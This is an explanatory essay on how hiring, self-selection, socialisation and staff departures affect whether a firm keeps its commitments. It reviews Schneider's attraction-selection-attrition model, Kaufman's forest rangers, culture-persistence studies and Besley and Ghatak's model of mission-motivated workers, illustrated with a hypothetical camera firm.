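# How hiring, self-selection and staff departures affect which of a firm's commitments last

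## How can a firm's commitments depend on the people it employs?

Firms often make *commitments*, which are standing promises to do something or refrain from it even when breaking the promise would be profitable. A firm might commit to refusing certain customers, for example, or to testing a product for longer than the law requires. Firms rely on employees to carry out the commitments that executives announce, and those employees change over time. Psychologists and economists who study organisations have therefore asked how hiring, people's own choices about where to work, and departures affect what a firm does. The best-known answer from psychology is the attraction-selection-attrition (ASA) model, which the American psychologist Benjamin Schneider developed in the early 1980s. Its classic statement is his 1987 article *The People Make the Place*.

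A firm's commitments can depend on what its employees choose to question or refuse. Suppose a hypothetical firm makes long-range thermal cameras and has promised never to sell them to armed forces. A trading company orders forty, supposedly for wildlife surveys, but also wants mounts strong enough for a heavy vehicle. The firm has never written down how thoroughly a sales clerk should check who is buying through a trading company, so the clerk can ask who will use the cameras or accept the stated purpose and take the commission. If the clerk accepts the order, an engineer has to adapt the mounts and may or may not ask a manager what they are for. A technician who travels to install the cameras and finds soldiers waiting can still refuse to unpack them.

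So a clerk who asks nothing has broken no rule. A *believer* is an employee who values a commitment for its own sake and not only because the job requires it. Other staff may keep the promise just as well when the buyer is plainly an army and a manager checks the paperwork. Believers make a difference in doubtful cases, where asking takes time and might lose the sale, and where nobody would notice if the clerk didn't ask. Believers can also be wrong about a buyer, since some trading companies really do supply people who count deer. Promises vary in how much they leave to people in the clerk's position.

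### Schneider's cycle

Psychologists in Schneider's field, the study of work, mostly explained what people did by their situation, such as the group, the technology or the structure of the organisation. In *Interactional Psychology and Organizational Behavior*, Schneider (1982) objected that laboratory experiments, a main support for this view, assign people to situations at random, which is not how people get jobs. People choose their employers and leave the ones that do not suit them. If they sort themselves in this way, the sorting may explain a difference in conduct between two firms, but an experiment with random assignment cannot show this. By 1987 he had developed the objection into a thesis, quoted by Jackson and Chung (2008) in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, that the attributes of people are the "fundamental determinants of organizational behavior".

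*Some Differences Make a Difference* (Jackson, Brett and colleagues, 1991) sets out the mechanism, a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. *Attraction* comes first, as people apply to organisations whose members they believe to be like themselves. During *selection*, the members who screen candidates also warm to people like themselves, and so tend to admit them. Newcomers and colleagues then get to know each other better than any interview allowed, and if the match turns out to be poor, the person who doesn't fit comes under pressure to leave. These departures are called *attrition*, whether the person resigns or the firm forces them out.

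At the camera firm, an engineer who doesn't want to work on weapons reads about the promise and applies, while another who would enjoy defence work applies elsewhere. The interviewers like the applicant, and many of them joined for the same reason. A salesman who came for the commissions thinks the promise is silly. He gets tired of losing orders and of his colleagues' silence when he complains, so he quits. The firm now has more people who believe in the promise, although nobody has changed their mind.

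Every step relies on an old finding in social psychology that people like those who resemble them. Billsberry (2004), in *ASA Theory*, traces the model back to this finding, citing among other work the "bogus stranger" experiments, in which subjects judged a fictitious person from a description of their attitudes. Subjects' liking for the stranger rose almost linearly with the share of attitudes they had in common.

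Schneider argued that if the cycle runs for long enough, the people in an organisation grow more and more alike. In a 1995 update of the model, he, Goldstein and Smith called this prediction the *homogeneity hypothesis*. Schneider had in mind similarity in personality, interests and values, though the update extended the predictions to demographic traits. He also expected the sorting to settle down as organisations age, so young organisations should lose staff at a higher rate than old ones. In *Do the People Make the Place?*, Van Iddekinge, Harrison and colleagues (2025) found uneven support for the model as a whole.

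Whether a commitment lasts depends heavily on which shared trait people sort on, and Schneider's model does not specify the trait. The camera firm's staff might come to resemble each other because they all love optics, or because they all went to the same two universities, while the share who believe in the promise stays the same. The cycle can also work against a promise, because it favours whatever the majority already has in common. If most of the staff no longer care who buys the cameras, the clerk who keeps holding up orders becomes the misfit, applicants who dislike weapons work hear that the promise means little, and the pressure that once drove out the salesman falls on the clerk.

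### Structure, culture and the founder

As well as arguing that like attracts like, Schneider treats a firm's goals, technology and structure as outcomes of who works there and what those people choose. Other researchers used these factors to explain how well an organisation performs. He summarises his position in *Work Context Interactions, Work Climate and Turnover* (Schneider, 1983), and had written a year earlier that work settings "emerge more than they are created". On this view, the camera firm's customer checks and its habit of arguing about doubtful buyers exist because certain people wanted them, and different people would let them lapse, or would keep the forms but stop reading them.

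Schneider (2020) gives vivid illustrations in *People Management in Work Organizations*, but they are not very strong evidence. He contrasts accounting firms with advertising agencies, and blames the failed merger of Chrysler and Mercedes on the two companies' having different kinds of people. But accountants would resemble each other even if none of them cared which accounting firm they worked for, so the contrast shows that people sort by occupation and leaves open whether they also sort by employer. The American and German car makers also differed in so many other ways that differences in staff cannot fully explain the merger's failure.

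A theory that people join those who are already like them must also explain how the group starts. The 1995 update explains this through the founder. *Embedding Leader Traits* (Giberson, 2020) quotes the update's claim that an organisation's goals are an "operationalization of the personality of the organization's founders", meaning that the founder's character takes practical form in what the organisation sets out to do. Those goals attract people with similar characters, and the founder picks the first members from among them. The cycle can then continue without the founder choosing every new member. If the camera firm's founder had left an arms manufacturer in disgust, the promise would probably be older than the first employee, and the first dozen employees would have known about it when they applied.

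The management scholar Edgar Schein reached a similar account by studying organisational culture. In Giberson's summary of Schein, founders embed their assumptions through what they pay attention to and the criteria they use to make decisions, and later reinforce them with structures and procedures. Schein (1983) was also interested in what happens when founders or owning families hand over to professional managers, which matters for any promise that began as one person's conviction. In Schneider's model, such a promise can survive the handover because the founder's values persist in the people the founder hired, but someone else then chooses new employees.

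### Socialisation and written rules

A firm can get the same conduct from staff who did not share its values when they were hired. One way is *socialisation*, the process by which people take on a firm's values and habits after joining. An indifferent clerk at the camera firm sits beside a colleague who always telephones the buyer, hears about the order that nearly went to a militia, and after two years telephones buyers too and feels strongly about it. Written rules can work even if the clerk never comes to care. If no camera may leave the warehouse without a signed statement from its final user, a clerk who finds this tiresome will still ask for the signature, at least as long as someone checks.

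Schneider thought that researchers had credited socialisation with effects that were partly due to selection. Their classic studies dealt with police officers, priests, military recruits, physicians and forest rangers, people in strict and often uniformed occupations whom training seemed to change greatly. But these people had chosen the occupation, and the organisation had chosen them, before training began. He pointed out that many police recruits had already served in the armed forces, so when military-style training produces disciplined officers, an observer cannot tell how much of their discipline came from the training. He accepted that work also changes people, and cited research over a ten-year period in which rewarding jobs strengthened the values that had led people to choose them, so that selection and socialisation reinforced each other.

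Socialisation and self-selection can both start from a wish to be among similar people. Billsberry lists a study of an American women's college with a strong liberal tradition among the roots of Schneider's model. Many students there came from conservative homes and adopted liberal attitudes to win their classmates' acceptance. They wanted to be among people like themselves, as the model supposes, but they achieved this by changing their attitudes when they could have left. The study is therefore odd evidence for a theory about who joins and who leaves, because it shows socialisation.

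The effect of rules is also hard to isolate, because people draft them and decide whether to enforce them. If Schneider is right about structure, a strict rule book is partly a sign of who works at the firm. But a regulator may impose a rule on staff who dislike it, and a rule may outlast everyone who wanted it. Still, a firm with many employees who believe in a commitment is likely to have strict rules and earnest training too, because those employees will have asked for them.

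Suppose a journalist learns that the camera firm has turned away six suspicious orders in five years. A written rule, the socialisation of new staff, or the hiring of people who already believed in the commitment could explain this record equally well. The explanations differ in what would happen if the firm's staff or hiring changed. If the refusals came from a written rule, the firm could replace every clerk and still refuse such orders. If they came from socialisation, it could hire almost anyone, provided that enough experienced staff stayed to pass on the habit. If they came from hiring believers, a recruiter who looked for different values could undo the commitment in a few years without changing the rules. To tell in advance which explanation is right, a researcher would have to measure what newcomers valued on their first day, ask them again some years later, and compare the people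 who left with those who stayed. The firm could gather this information, but outsiders almost never see it.

### Kaufman's forest rangers

A much older study, Herbert Kaufman's *The Forest Ranger* (2006, first published in 1960), shows all of these methods at work in one organisation. Kaufman, a political scientist, asked how the United States Forest Service kept control of officers who worked far from their superiors and mostly on their own. He studied five rangers in different parts of the country. Each ran a district, fought fires, managed commercial use of the land and protected the forest, and each had reasons to depart from the Service's policies. Instructions were hard to communicate over such distances. Local firms that wanted timber or other resources were in constant contact with the ranger, and headquarters was not, so a ranger might come to care more about the neighbours than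 about the Service. *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the book, calls this danger "going native".

The rangers still followed the Service's policy, and Kaufman groups the reasons in a way that anticipates the later debate. The Service made many decisions in advance, through a manual that authorised some actions and prohibited others. It watched for deviation through inspections, reports and official diaries, and it moved rangers between districts before they could form strong local ties. It also chose recruits who would fit (one part of the book is headed "Selecting Men Who Fit"), trained them after entry, and encouraged them to identify with the Service. The aim was to have people who were both able and willing to carry out its decisions. Kaufman called the result "Voluntary Conformity". A ranger alone in the woods with a timber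 company's agent tended to decide as headquarters would have wished, and to regard the decision as his own.

That ranger is in much the same position as the clerk with the order for forty cameras. Kaufman's study makes it plausible that recruitment and training can keep a policy consistent across hundreds of decisions that no superior sees. It cannot show how much recruitment and training contributed, because the Forest Service combined them with the manual, the diaries and the transfers, and there was no otherwise similar agency without one of these practices to compare it with.

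### The danger of a workforce that is too alike

Schneider warned that the cycle, by making a workforce more like-minded, can over time carry an organisation into a narrow niche and then into decay. People who share a temperament and an outlook tend to notice and miss the same things, so they may be slow to see that the world around them has changed. In Billsberry's account of the prediction, such organisations become ingrown and resistant to change. Schneider's remedy was to attract, select and keep some newcomers who do not subscribe to the organisation's norms and who will push it to change. That is hard to reconcile with his 2020 advice to managers to hire people who fit "the ways the organization works".

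Keeping a promise even when breaking it would be profitable is a form of resistance to change, so an outsider who relies on the camera firm's promise may welcome the stubbornness that worried Schneider. His remedy, taken literally, would bring in people who think the promise is a mistake. A firm could try to recruit people who share the commitment but differ in everything else. The model doesn't rule this out, but the firm would have to counteract interviewers' preference for people who resemble them in other ways too.

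Having staff who are too alike can also damage the promise directly. The camera firm's founder was thinking of armies. If the next questionable buyer is a private company that guards a border, staff who all learned to watch for military buyers may approve the order without questioning it, whereas a colleague with a different background might have objected.

In *The Forest Ranger*, Kaufman had a similar worry about an organisation so unified and so well adapted to its surroundings, and his conclusion discusses "The Hazards of Managerial Success". Those surroundings did change. *Herbert Kaufman's Forest Ranger Thirty Years Later* (Tipple and Wellman, 1991) describes how outside developments transformed the Forest Service, in the words of its subtitle, "From Simplicity and Homogeneity to Complexity and Diversity". Iverson, an economist at the agency for 29 years, is harsher in *Kaufman's Paradox*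 (2017). He complains that the agency fails to take account of its social context, and he sees the organisation Kaufman described as the model for this isolation. Iverson was also a founding board member of Forest Service Employees for Environmental Ethics, so the agency had not hired only people who conformed.

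## Does the cycle make a firm's staff alike?

Researchers have cited Schneider's prediction far more often than they have tested it. Van Iddekinge and colleagues reviewed more than 6,000 articles that cite the model and found 321 studies that based a hypothesis on it. Only 77 of those tested any part of the model. Most of the research was on individuals, teams or occupations, although Schneider's theory is about whole organisations. Just one published study directly tested whether the cycle makes an organisation's members more alike.

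The shortage is understandable, because researchers can rarely follow a firm's staff from hiring to departure. Instead, they have mostly compared many firms at one moment to see whether the people in one differ from those in another.

### Differences between firms

*Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998), the best-known study of firms at a single point in time, compared the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator scores of about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations. The Indicator is a personality questionnaire with four scales, one of which runs from extraversion to introversion. If firms collect people of a particular kind, their managers' average scores should differ between firms by more than chance would produce, and they did. The employer accounted for 24% of the variation across the four scales together, or 16% after the researchers allowed for differences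 between industries.

A European replication, *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, found a much smaller effect among 2,745 managers from 165 organisations in 30 countries. The employer accounted for between less than 1% and about 4% of the variation, depending on the personality scale. Differences between individuals accounted for at least 92% on every scale. The American and European percentages are not directly comparable, because the European researchers used a different statistical model and reported each scale separately. They suggest reanalysing the American data in the same way.

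An effect of 4% is too small for anyone who works at the firm to notice. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and take a firm whose managers are on average more extraverted than those of five firms in six. About 58% of its managers would score above the general average for extraversion, compared with 50% at an ordinary firm, and a visitor who met a dozen of them would not notice the difference.

### Agreement within firms

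Schneider predicted that a firm's members would resemble each other, which these comparisons don't quite measure. Bradley-Geist and Landis (2012), in *Homogeneity of Personality in Occupations and Organizations*, objected that researchers had used differences between groups as evidence of agreement within them. For example, the camera firm's staff might score from 25 to 85 on a test of caution, averaging 55, while a rival's staff score from 15 to 75, averaging 45. With enough employees, a statistical test would show a clear difference between the firms. Yet each firm would employ both reckless and timid people, so its staff would not be alike in any ordinary sense.

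Bradley-Geist and Landis tested the prediction directly by measuring how far the members of each group differed from the group's average. In their sample of 1,103 managers from 25 organisations, managers in most groups were fairly alike on most of the scales. The exception was the scale that separates people who rely on their senses from people who rely on intuition, on which managers in the same group varied a good deal. Bradley-Geist and Landis therefore largely agreed with the usual conclusion, though they rejected the inference behind it.

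The European researchers also measured agreement and found less of it. On two of the four scales, between 34% and 39% of organisations showed more agreement than chance would explain, and on the other two only about 11% did. The researchers assumed that chance would make every score equally common, which they acknowledge exaggerates similarity. Real scores bunch towards the middle, so even a firm whose managers were chosen at random might have passed the test. But the test could also easily have missed real agreement, because the average organisation contributed only 17 managers and some contributed two. Agreement was more common within countries than within organisations, which may partly reflect the larger number of managers from each country.

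The two direct tests also disagree about which traits people share. The senses-or-intuition scale, on which Bradley-Geist and Landis found the most variety, was one of the two with the most agreement in Europe. If the cycle affected personality in the same way everywhere, the tests should find similarity on the same traits. Schneider could reply that founders differ in character, so one firm sorts people by extraversion and another by a different trait. That defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because similarity on any trait would then support it.

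### Change over time

None of these snapshots can show a workforce becoming more alike. Oh, Han and colleagues (2018) tried to measure that change in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, which is probably the one direct test that Van Iddekinge and colleagues counted. According to the Fox School of Business, in *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?*, they followed employees of three South Korean companies: a manufacturer, a bank and a drug maker. They concluded that similarity within firms did grow, to varying degrees and most clearly in extraversion. When they separated the three stages of the cycle, they found that selection did the most to make members of a firm alike and that attraction did the most to make the firms different from one another.

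The review's tally looks less favourable. Hirota (2026), in *Forced Coincidence and Its Boundary in Finite Condition Structures*, a mathematical paper on how groups dissolve, cites the review's figures for the one study that examined homogeneity over time. Variation within firms fell in 42.5% of cases and rose in 57.5%, whereas it would fall in about half if nothing systematic were happening. A few large falls could outweigh more numerous small rises, so the tally does not strictly contradict what Oh and colleagues concluded. But the best evidence for the central prediction comes from three companies and depends on how one adds up the results.

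An earlier study found no evidence that attrition alone changed the mix of personalities among a firm's staff. Bretz and Dreher (1990), in *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis*, examined 529 managerial, professional and technical staff whom a multinational oil company had hired between 1964 and 1966. All took a test of ten personality traits within two years of joining, and 174 were still there after fifteen years. If misfits leave, the scores of those who stay should have a different average from the original intake's or vary less, but Bretz and Dreher found neither.

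They argued that a sample of this size would have revealed virtually any effect. But their calculation averaged the number of people remaining at four points (529, 417, 307 and 174), so it counted the longest-serving employees four times, and the study was less sensitive than they believed. Everyone tested had also already chosen to join the oil company and been hired, so attraction and selection could have had an effect that the results didn't show.

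A British study of 344 managers in four organisations, which Billsberry reviews, fits the same pattern. It supported attraction and selection but not attrition, because senior managers were no closer to their organisation's typical personality than junior managers were. Differences in background do seem to be linked to departures. In Jackson and colleagues' work on American banks, executives who differed more from the rest of the top team in characteristics such as age, education and experience were more likely to leave. For personality, though, the evidence suggests that who applies and who is hired matter more than who leaves. If a trait of this kind mattered to a commitment, an outsider would learn more from how the firm recruits than from how many people resign.

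### Similarity and performance

Van Iddekinge and colleagues report that several studies found that more similar workforces performed better, although Schneider had expected like-minded organisations to do worse in the end. Schneider co-wrote one of these studies, published in 2017. According to *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, he and Dave Bartram studied 152 organisations and found that greater similarity was associated with better financial performance for four of the five main personality traits, all except extraversion. Another study found that military teams whose members were equally agreeable earned higher performance ratings than mixed teams.

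These results are weaker evidence against Schneider than they first appear. A firm that was losing its ability to adapt, as he feared, could still perform very well until its surroundings changed. Success might also make a firm's staff more alike, if prosperous firms can be choosier about whom they hire. But the results count against the idea that a like-minded workforce necessarily hurts a firm's performance in ordinary years. If it did, competition would tend to drive out firms whose staff believe in their commitments, and those commitments would end with the firms.

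### From personality to values

Values are more relevant than personality to whether a promise will last. An extravert and an introvert at the camera firm can be equally unwilling to sell to an army. After their own null result, Bretz and Dreher recommended that researchers turn to values, attitudes and interests.

Researchers usually measure how well a person fits an organisation with the Organizational Culture Profile, a set of 54 cards with short statements of values that can describe either one. In 1991 the management scholar Jennifer Chatman, who had helped to design the profile, published a study of newly hired auditors at large American accounting firms. The newcomers sorted the cards in order of what they wanted from a workplace, and experienced staff sorted them in order of how well they described the firm. Chatman measured fit by how closely the two orders matched. Auditors who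 fitted well on arrival tended to stay longer.

This design avoids two problems that weaken Schneider's own illustrations. Everyone in the study was an auditor, so a difference between accountants and other people cannot explain the result. And Chatman measured the newcomers' values when they arrived, before the firm had much time to change them. Socialisation still continued after that. *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality* reports that, in research on values by Chatman and others in those years, fit predicted who left and how well people performed, but the values of people and organisations also moved closer together. A firm could therefore end up with like-minded auditors partly because the others quit and partly because some of them adopted the firm's values.

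The evidence that people apply to firms that share their values is weaker. Billsberry studied 621 people who had applied to nine British utility companies. He compared their values with those of their potential colleagues, the companies' senior managers, and people looking for similar work. The applicants' values resembled those of others who wanted the same type of work. Once he allowed for this, he found no sign that they had picked a company whose values matched their own. He concluded that they had chosen a kind of job, and suggested that familiarity with a company and living near it may affect where people apply more than Schneider supposed.

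Billsberry also describes a study in which 273 students rated employers that had just interviewed them. The more the students believed that an employer shared their values, the more they intended to take the job, but the correlation was only 0.24, so perceived fit accounted for about 6% of the variation in their intentions. Perceived fit can also differ from actual fit, because someone outside a firm may not know what it values. An electricity company gives applicants little evidence of its values. A firm with a well-known promise gives them more, so the results from the utilities may understate such a firm's ability to attract people who agree with it.

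### How long a firm's culture lasts

If people with the wrong values tend to leave, and those who stay choose and train the next recruits, a firm's values should change slowly even as its staff change. In *Set in Stone*, Li, Liu and colleagues tested this on 6,917 listed companies between 2002 and 2021, a far larger sample than in any of the personality studies. They used earnings calls, in which executives discuss a company's results with investors, and a dictionary, produced by machine learning, of words associated with five values: innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork. The more often these words came up in the question-and-answer part of the calls, the higher the company's culture score for that year.

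Li and colleagues sorted the companies into four groups by score and followed each group for ten years. The gap between the top and bottom groups shrank from about 14 points to about 8, mostly in the first few years. More than half of the original gap therefore lasted a decade.

They then estimated how much of the variation in scores was attributable to the company and how much to its chief executive. For 2,587 of the larger companies, they fitted a model with a constant for each company (a *firm fixed effect*), each chief executive and each year. The model explained about three-quarters of the variation. Companies accounted for 86% of the explained variation, chief executives for 13% and years for 1%. Many companies had only one chief executive in the period, which makes the two hard to separate, so the researchers repeated the analysis on 122 companies connected by executives who had moved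 between them. In that group, the companies' share rose to 95% and the chief executives' share fell to 1%.

A firm fixed effect shows that something about a company stays the same, but not what it is. It could be the staff, the industry, the written rules or the way the company has always talked to investors. To help find the source, Li and colleagues studied 1,236 companies that went public in 2002 or later. Companies whose culture score was one standard deviation higher when they went public later scored 0.45 of a standard deviation higher, after controlling for size, age, industry and finances. No other factor in the analysis predicted later culture as well. The initial score still predicted later culture when the researchers excluded years in which a founder was chief executive or sat on the board, but in that analysis the link weakened somewhat over time. Founders therefore seem to help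 preserve a culture while they remain, though much of it survives without them.

Flotation is a late starting point. The median company with a known founding date was nine years old when it floated, and many of its first employees may already have left.

Replacing top executives had little lasting effect on a firm's culture score. After a board dismissed a chief executive for poor performance, the score shifted for two years and returned to its earlier level in the third. It also recovered when half or even three-quarters of the other top executives left at the same time. A simple version of "the people make the place" would predict a larger effect from replacing the people with the most power. Schneider's model fits this result if the remaining employees maintain the culture, or if boards pick successors who suit it. Li and colleagues found some evidence that boards pick such successors,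 but they inferred executives' attitudes to uncertainty from the usual national origin of their surnames. A company's culture predicted almost none of the variation in that measure.

Their evidence on ordinary employees bears more directly on attrition. It covers 1.8 million immigrant workers at 3,538 firms, for a total of 8.1 million employee-years. The researchers took job histories from LinkedIn, inferred each worker's country of origin from where they had studied as an undergraduate, and assigned them that country's average values from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. They then measured how closely these values matched the employer's culture. Workers whose assigned values matched less closely were more likely to leave in a given year.

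The analysis also controlled for each worker's general tendency to change jobs. Because a person's country of origin never changes, the result depends on differences in how well the same person matched different employers, or the same employer at different times. So a tendency for people from certain countries to change jobs more often can't explain the result. But country of origin is a crude proxy for a person's values. Two graduates of the same Brazilian university may care about very different things at work, and emigrants are unlikely to be typical of the country they left. The study also covered only immigrants.

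### What a culture score misses

Executives can talk about integrity and still act dishonestly. Li and colleagues examined 190 cases of accounting fraud and found no statistically significant change in culture scores in the years around the fraud. They take this as further evidence that culture persists, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt that the scores track conduct, since a measure that includes integrity should change when a company falsifies its accounts.

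The researchers checked whether persistence was just a habit of speech among executives by building a second score from about four million employee reviews on the website Glassdoor. This score was just as stable, and they found similar stability at companies that had never gone public. The reviews are useful support because employees have less reason than executives to flatter the firm. But reviews describe a workplace, and few employees know whether the firm turned away a doubtful buyer last year.

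Bradley-Geist and Landis's objection also applies here. A stable difference between companies does not show that the people in each one agree. A company could keep the same average for twenty years while its staff disagreed throughout.

The finding most relevant to a specific commitment is that people whose values clash with their employer's are more likely to leave. It appears among both Chatman's auditors and the immigrant workers, despite very different methods. Whether it extends to a clash over a single promise probably depends on how often the promise comes up at work. At the camera firm, a salesman who thinks the ban on military buyers is foolish is reminded of it every time he loses an order because of it. If the promise were a line in the annual report that never lost anyone a sale, nobody would have a reason to resign over it or to join because of it.

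None of these studies asked employees about a particular promise, and measures of general values are a poor substitute. The camera firm could begin selling to armies and keep the same scores for innovation, quality and teamwork, because an engineer can value all three while adapting a mount for a tank. Slow cultural change helps preserve the promise if the founder was careful about buyers from the start. It may not help if the firm sold to anyone for its first ten years and announced the promise afterwards, because most of its habits, and many of the people who hire its new staff, would date from before the promise.

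## Whom does a mission attract, and what does high pay do to the mix?

Economists ask what a worker would give up to work for a firm whose purpose they share. An engineer who dislikes weapons might accept a lower salary from the camera firm than from an arms manufacturer, and the difference is roughly what the firm's promise is worth to the engineer. This approach gives definite predictions about who takes a job at a given wage, how hard they work, and what they do if the firm changes its purpose.

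A *mission-motivated employee* gains something besides pay when the organisation achieves its purpose. A believer is such an employee whenever the commitment is part of that purpose, as it is at the camera firm. The economists Besley and Ghatak modelled such workers in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). They were thinking mainly of schools, charities and public agencies, but they add that the same sorting can matter in "socially responsible" companies that seek a profit, such as the cosmetics chain the Body Shop.

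### A model of a motivated worker

The model has one employer, one worker and a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of success. Effort lowers the worker's payoff by e²/2, so each extra bit of effort lowers it by more than the last. Success is worth π to the employer and, apart from any pay, θ to the worker. θ is zero for a worker who doesn't care about the mission, and it is higher when the employer's mission is closer to the worker's own.

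The employer cannot see effort, so it cannot pay for it directly. Instead, it pays a fixed wage, plus a bonus *b* if the project succeeds. Because the worker has no savings, the employer cannot fine the worker for failure or push the fixed wage below subsistence.

On top of the fixed wage, the worker expects to gain e(b + θ) − e²/2. One more unit of effort brings b + θ and costs e, so the worker stops where the two are equal:

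e = b + θ

Putting this back into the worker's gain gives e²/2. The employer keeps π − b from a success, and a success happens with probability b + θ, so its expected profit before the fixed wage is (π − b)(b + θ). This is highest when

b = (π − θ)/2

or when b is zero, if the worker values success more than the employer does. Both results assume that the worker has no better offer elsewhere. If there is one, the employer has to match it.

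Suppose success is worth 0.8 to the camera firm. An engineer who believes in its promise, with a θ of 0.4, gets a bonus of 0.2 and exerts an effort of 0.6, while an engineer who doesn't care gets twice the bonus and exerts only 0.4. The last row below shows what happens to the believer if the firm changes its mission but keeps the bonus the same.

| | θ | Bonus | Effort | Worker's gain | Firm's profit |
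|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Indifferent worker | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Believer after the change | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.18 |

(Besley and Ghatak require π + θ to be less than 1, which guarantees that effort stays below 1 in every case they consider. These numbers break that rule, but no effort in the example reaches 1, so the formulas still apply.)

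The believer is better off than the indifferent engineer but costs the firm less, with an expected bonus of 0.12 rather than 0.16. So organisations with a mission should show more effort where bonuses are smaller. Besley and Ghatak stress that this result comes entirely from who works where. For any one worker, a bigger bonus still produces more effort. They cite studies in which American for-profit hospitals relied more on performance bonuses for their managers than nonprofit hospitals did. The model fits this finding, but the same pattern would appear if nonprofit hospitals found good management harder to measure.

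Employers and workers who share a mission also tend to end up together. A matched pair produces more than a mismatched one, so if a believer works for an indifferent employer while a like-minded employer has hired a worker who doesn't share the mission, the believer and the like-minded employer can strike a deal that benefits them both. This resembles attraction in the ASA cycle, but the model doesn't require people to enjoy the company of others like them. It does assume that everyone can see everyone else's type, which interviewers can't do in practice.

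The model describes the engineer better than the sales clerk. The engineer's θ and the bonus both reward a camera that works. A clerk who believes in the promise turns orders away, but a commission on sales rewards taking them, so the larger the commission, the more money the clerk gives up by keeping the promise.

### When the mission changes

Suppose the camera firm starts selling to armies. The believing engineer still likes building cameras, and some will go to biologists, so θ falls to 0.1 rather than zero. At the old bonus, the engineer's effort halves and the gain from staying drops from 0.18 to 0.045. Believing engineers whose best outside offer lies between those two values now leave. The indifferent engineer's gain is still 0.08, so that engineer has no new reason to leave.

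Believers without a good offer stay and work half as hard. A journalist who counted resignations would miss them.

The firm could raise the bonus to keep some of the engineers who would otherwise leave. Its best bonus for a worker with a θ of 0.1 is 0.35, which lifts the engineer's gain to about 0.10. To restore the full gain of 0.18, the firm would have to raise the original bonus by 0.3, the same amount by which it lowered θ.

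Owners who can foresee all this may decide not to change the mission. When the firm sets the best bonus, its profit before the fixed wage is (π + θ)²/4. Suppose military orders would raise the value of success from 0.8 to 1.0. If the engineers were indifferent to the mission, profit would rise from 0.16 to 0.25, and the firm would take the orders. If they were believers whose θ fell from 0.4 to 0.1, profit would fall from 0.36 to about 0.30, and even an owner who cared only about money would turn the orders down. Breaking the promise would raise profit only if success were worth more than 1.1. The believers protect the promise because they would work less hard if the firm broke it, even if none of them protested or resigned.

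Besley and Ghatak present this mainly as a drawback, and use it to explain why public bureaucracies resist innovations that pass ordinary financial tests. Staff protect whatever they are attached to, which may not be the part of a commitment that matters to anyone else. If a firm's engineers joined because it tested every product by hand, they might resist an automated test that caught more faults.

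The protection also depends on how quickly the firm can replace its engineers, a process Besley and Ghatak call "rematching". If the camera firm found engineers who liked military work as much as the old ones disliked it, θ would return to 0.4 and profit would rise to 0.49, well above what the firm earned while it kept its promise. Besley and Ghatak therefore expect morale and output to fall when an organisation changes its mission, then recover as new people arrive. They quote the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who described recruiting professionals with congenial values as one strategy for changing an organisation.

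An employer can also adjust the mission to suit the worker. In one version of the model, an employer that could fix the mission in advance by contract would choose a point halfway between its own ideal and the worker's, because the compromise raises effort and saves on bonuses. Without such a contract, the employer picks its own ideal once the worker has joined. Applicants who suspect this will be reluctant to join or will want more money. Besley and Ghatak suggest that this worry helps explain why some organisations adopt nonprofit status, which limits what the people in charge can gain by letting the mission drift.

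### Sorting by belief

The workers in this model differ in what they want, but workers can also differ in what they think is true. One clerk at the camera firm may think it wrong to sell to armies. Another may have no objection but think a scandal over a military sale would ruin the firm. Both check buyers carefully, but only the first is a believer. The second would stop checking if a rival sold to armies for ten years without a scandal.

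*On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010) models how a firm's members come to share beliefs and values, often without anyone intending it. As in the ASA cycle, managers screen applicants and applicants choose where to work. Staff under the same manager also learn from the same experience, which brings their views closer together.

Managers with strong beliefs have more reason to hire people who share them, particularly for jobs that involve important decisions. Suppose the camera firm's manager is 90% sure that thorough checks are good for business, but has to leave the checking to a clerk. The manager sees a 90% chance that a clerk who agrees will do the right thing, and a 10% chance that one who disagrees will. A manager who was only 55% sure would put those chances at 55% and 45%, and might reasonably hire whichever clerk was better with customers.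 Van den Steen finds that culture is stronger where the manager has strong beliefs and employees make important decisions. It is also stronger in older and more successful firms, and among a firm's more important employees.

An outsider who thought the question about checks was a toss-up would see nothing to gain from hiring the clerk who agrees with the manager. This helps to explain Van den Steen's conclusion that firms may, from an outsider's perspective, invest too much in their culture. Turning down a more able applicant for a like-minded one makes sense only to someone as confident as the manager. But the outsider in this argument wants the firm to make good decisions, whereas someone who relies on a particular promise could think the like-minded applicant the better choice.

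Van den Steen also shows how a culture can outlast turnover, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that culture scores recovered after chief executives were replaced. His model gives a reason success might strengthen a culture, a possibility that the studies of similarity and performance left open.

### Who takes work that others refuse

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that opera singers and dancers earned "exorbitant rewards" because the public looked down on their profession. If opinion changed, he thought, more people would apply and the pay would fall. The economists Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, tested this idea in the laboratory. (This is Florian Schneider, not the psychologist who proposed the ASA model.)

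The researchers first measured the honesty of 240 participants in Zurich. Each participant saw the roll of a die on a screen and reported a number to another person. Reporting a higher number earned the participant more money, but a false report could cost the other person money and reduce a donation to UNICEF for treating children with malaria. The researchers collected each participant's report for every possible roll. Sixty-six participants lied at least once to earn more and never lied in a way that earned them less. Almost all of the other 174 told the truth every time.

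The participants then competed in groups of six for paid work over 15 rounds. In 28 of the 40 groups, the job was to deceive a client. The worker had to recommend the one option out of ten that gave the client nothing and reduced the donation, and assure the client in writing that it was the best. In the other 12 groups, the worker recommended one of the nine good options. The two jobs took the same effort, and computers played the employers, so only the morality of the work differed.

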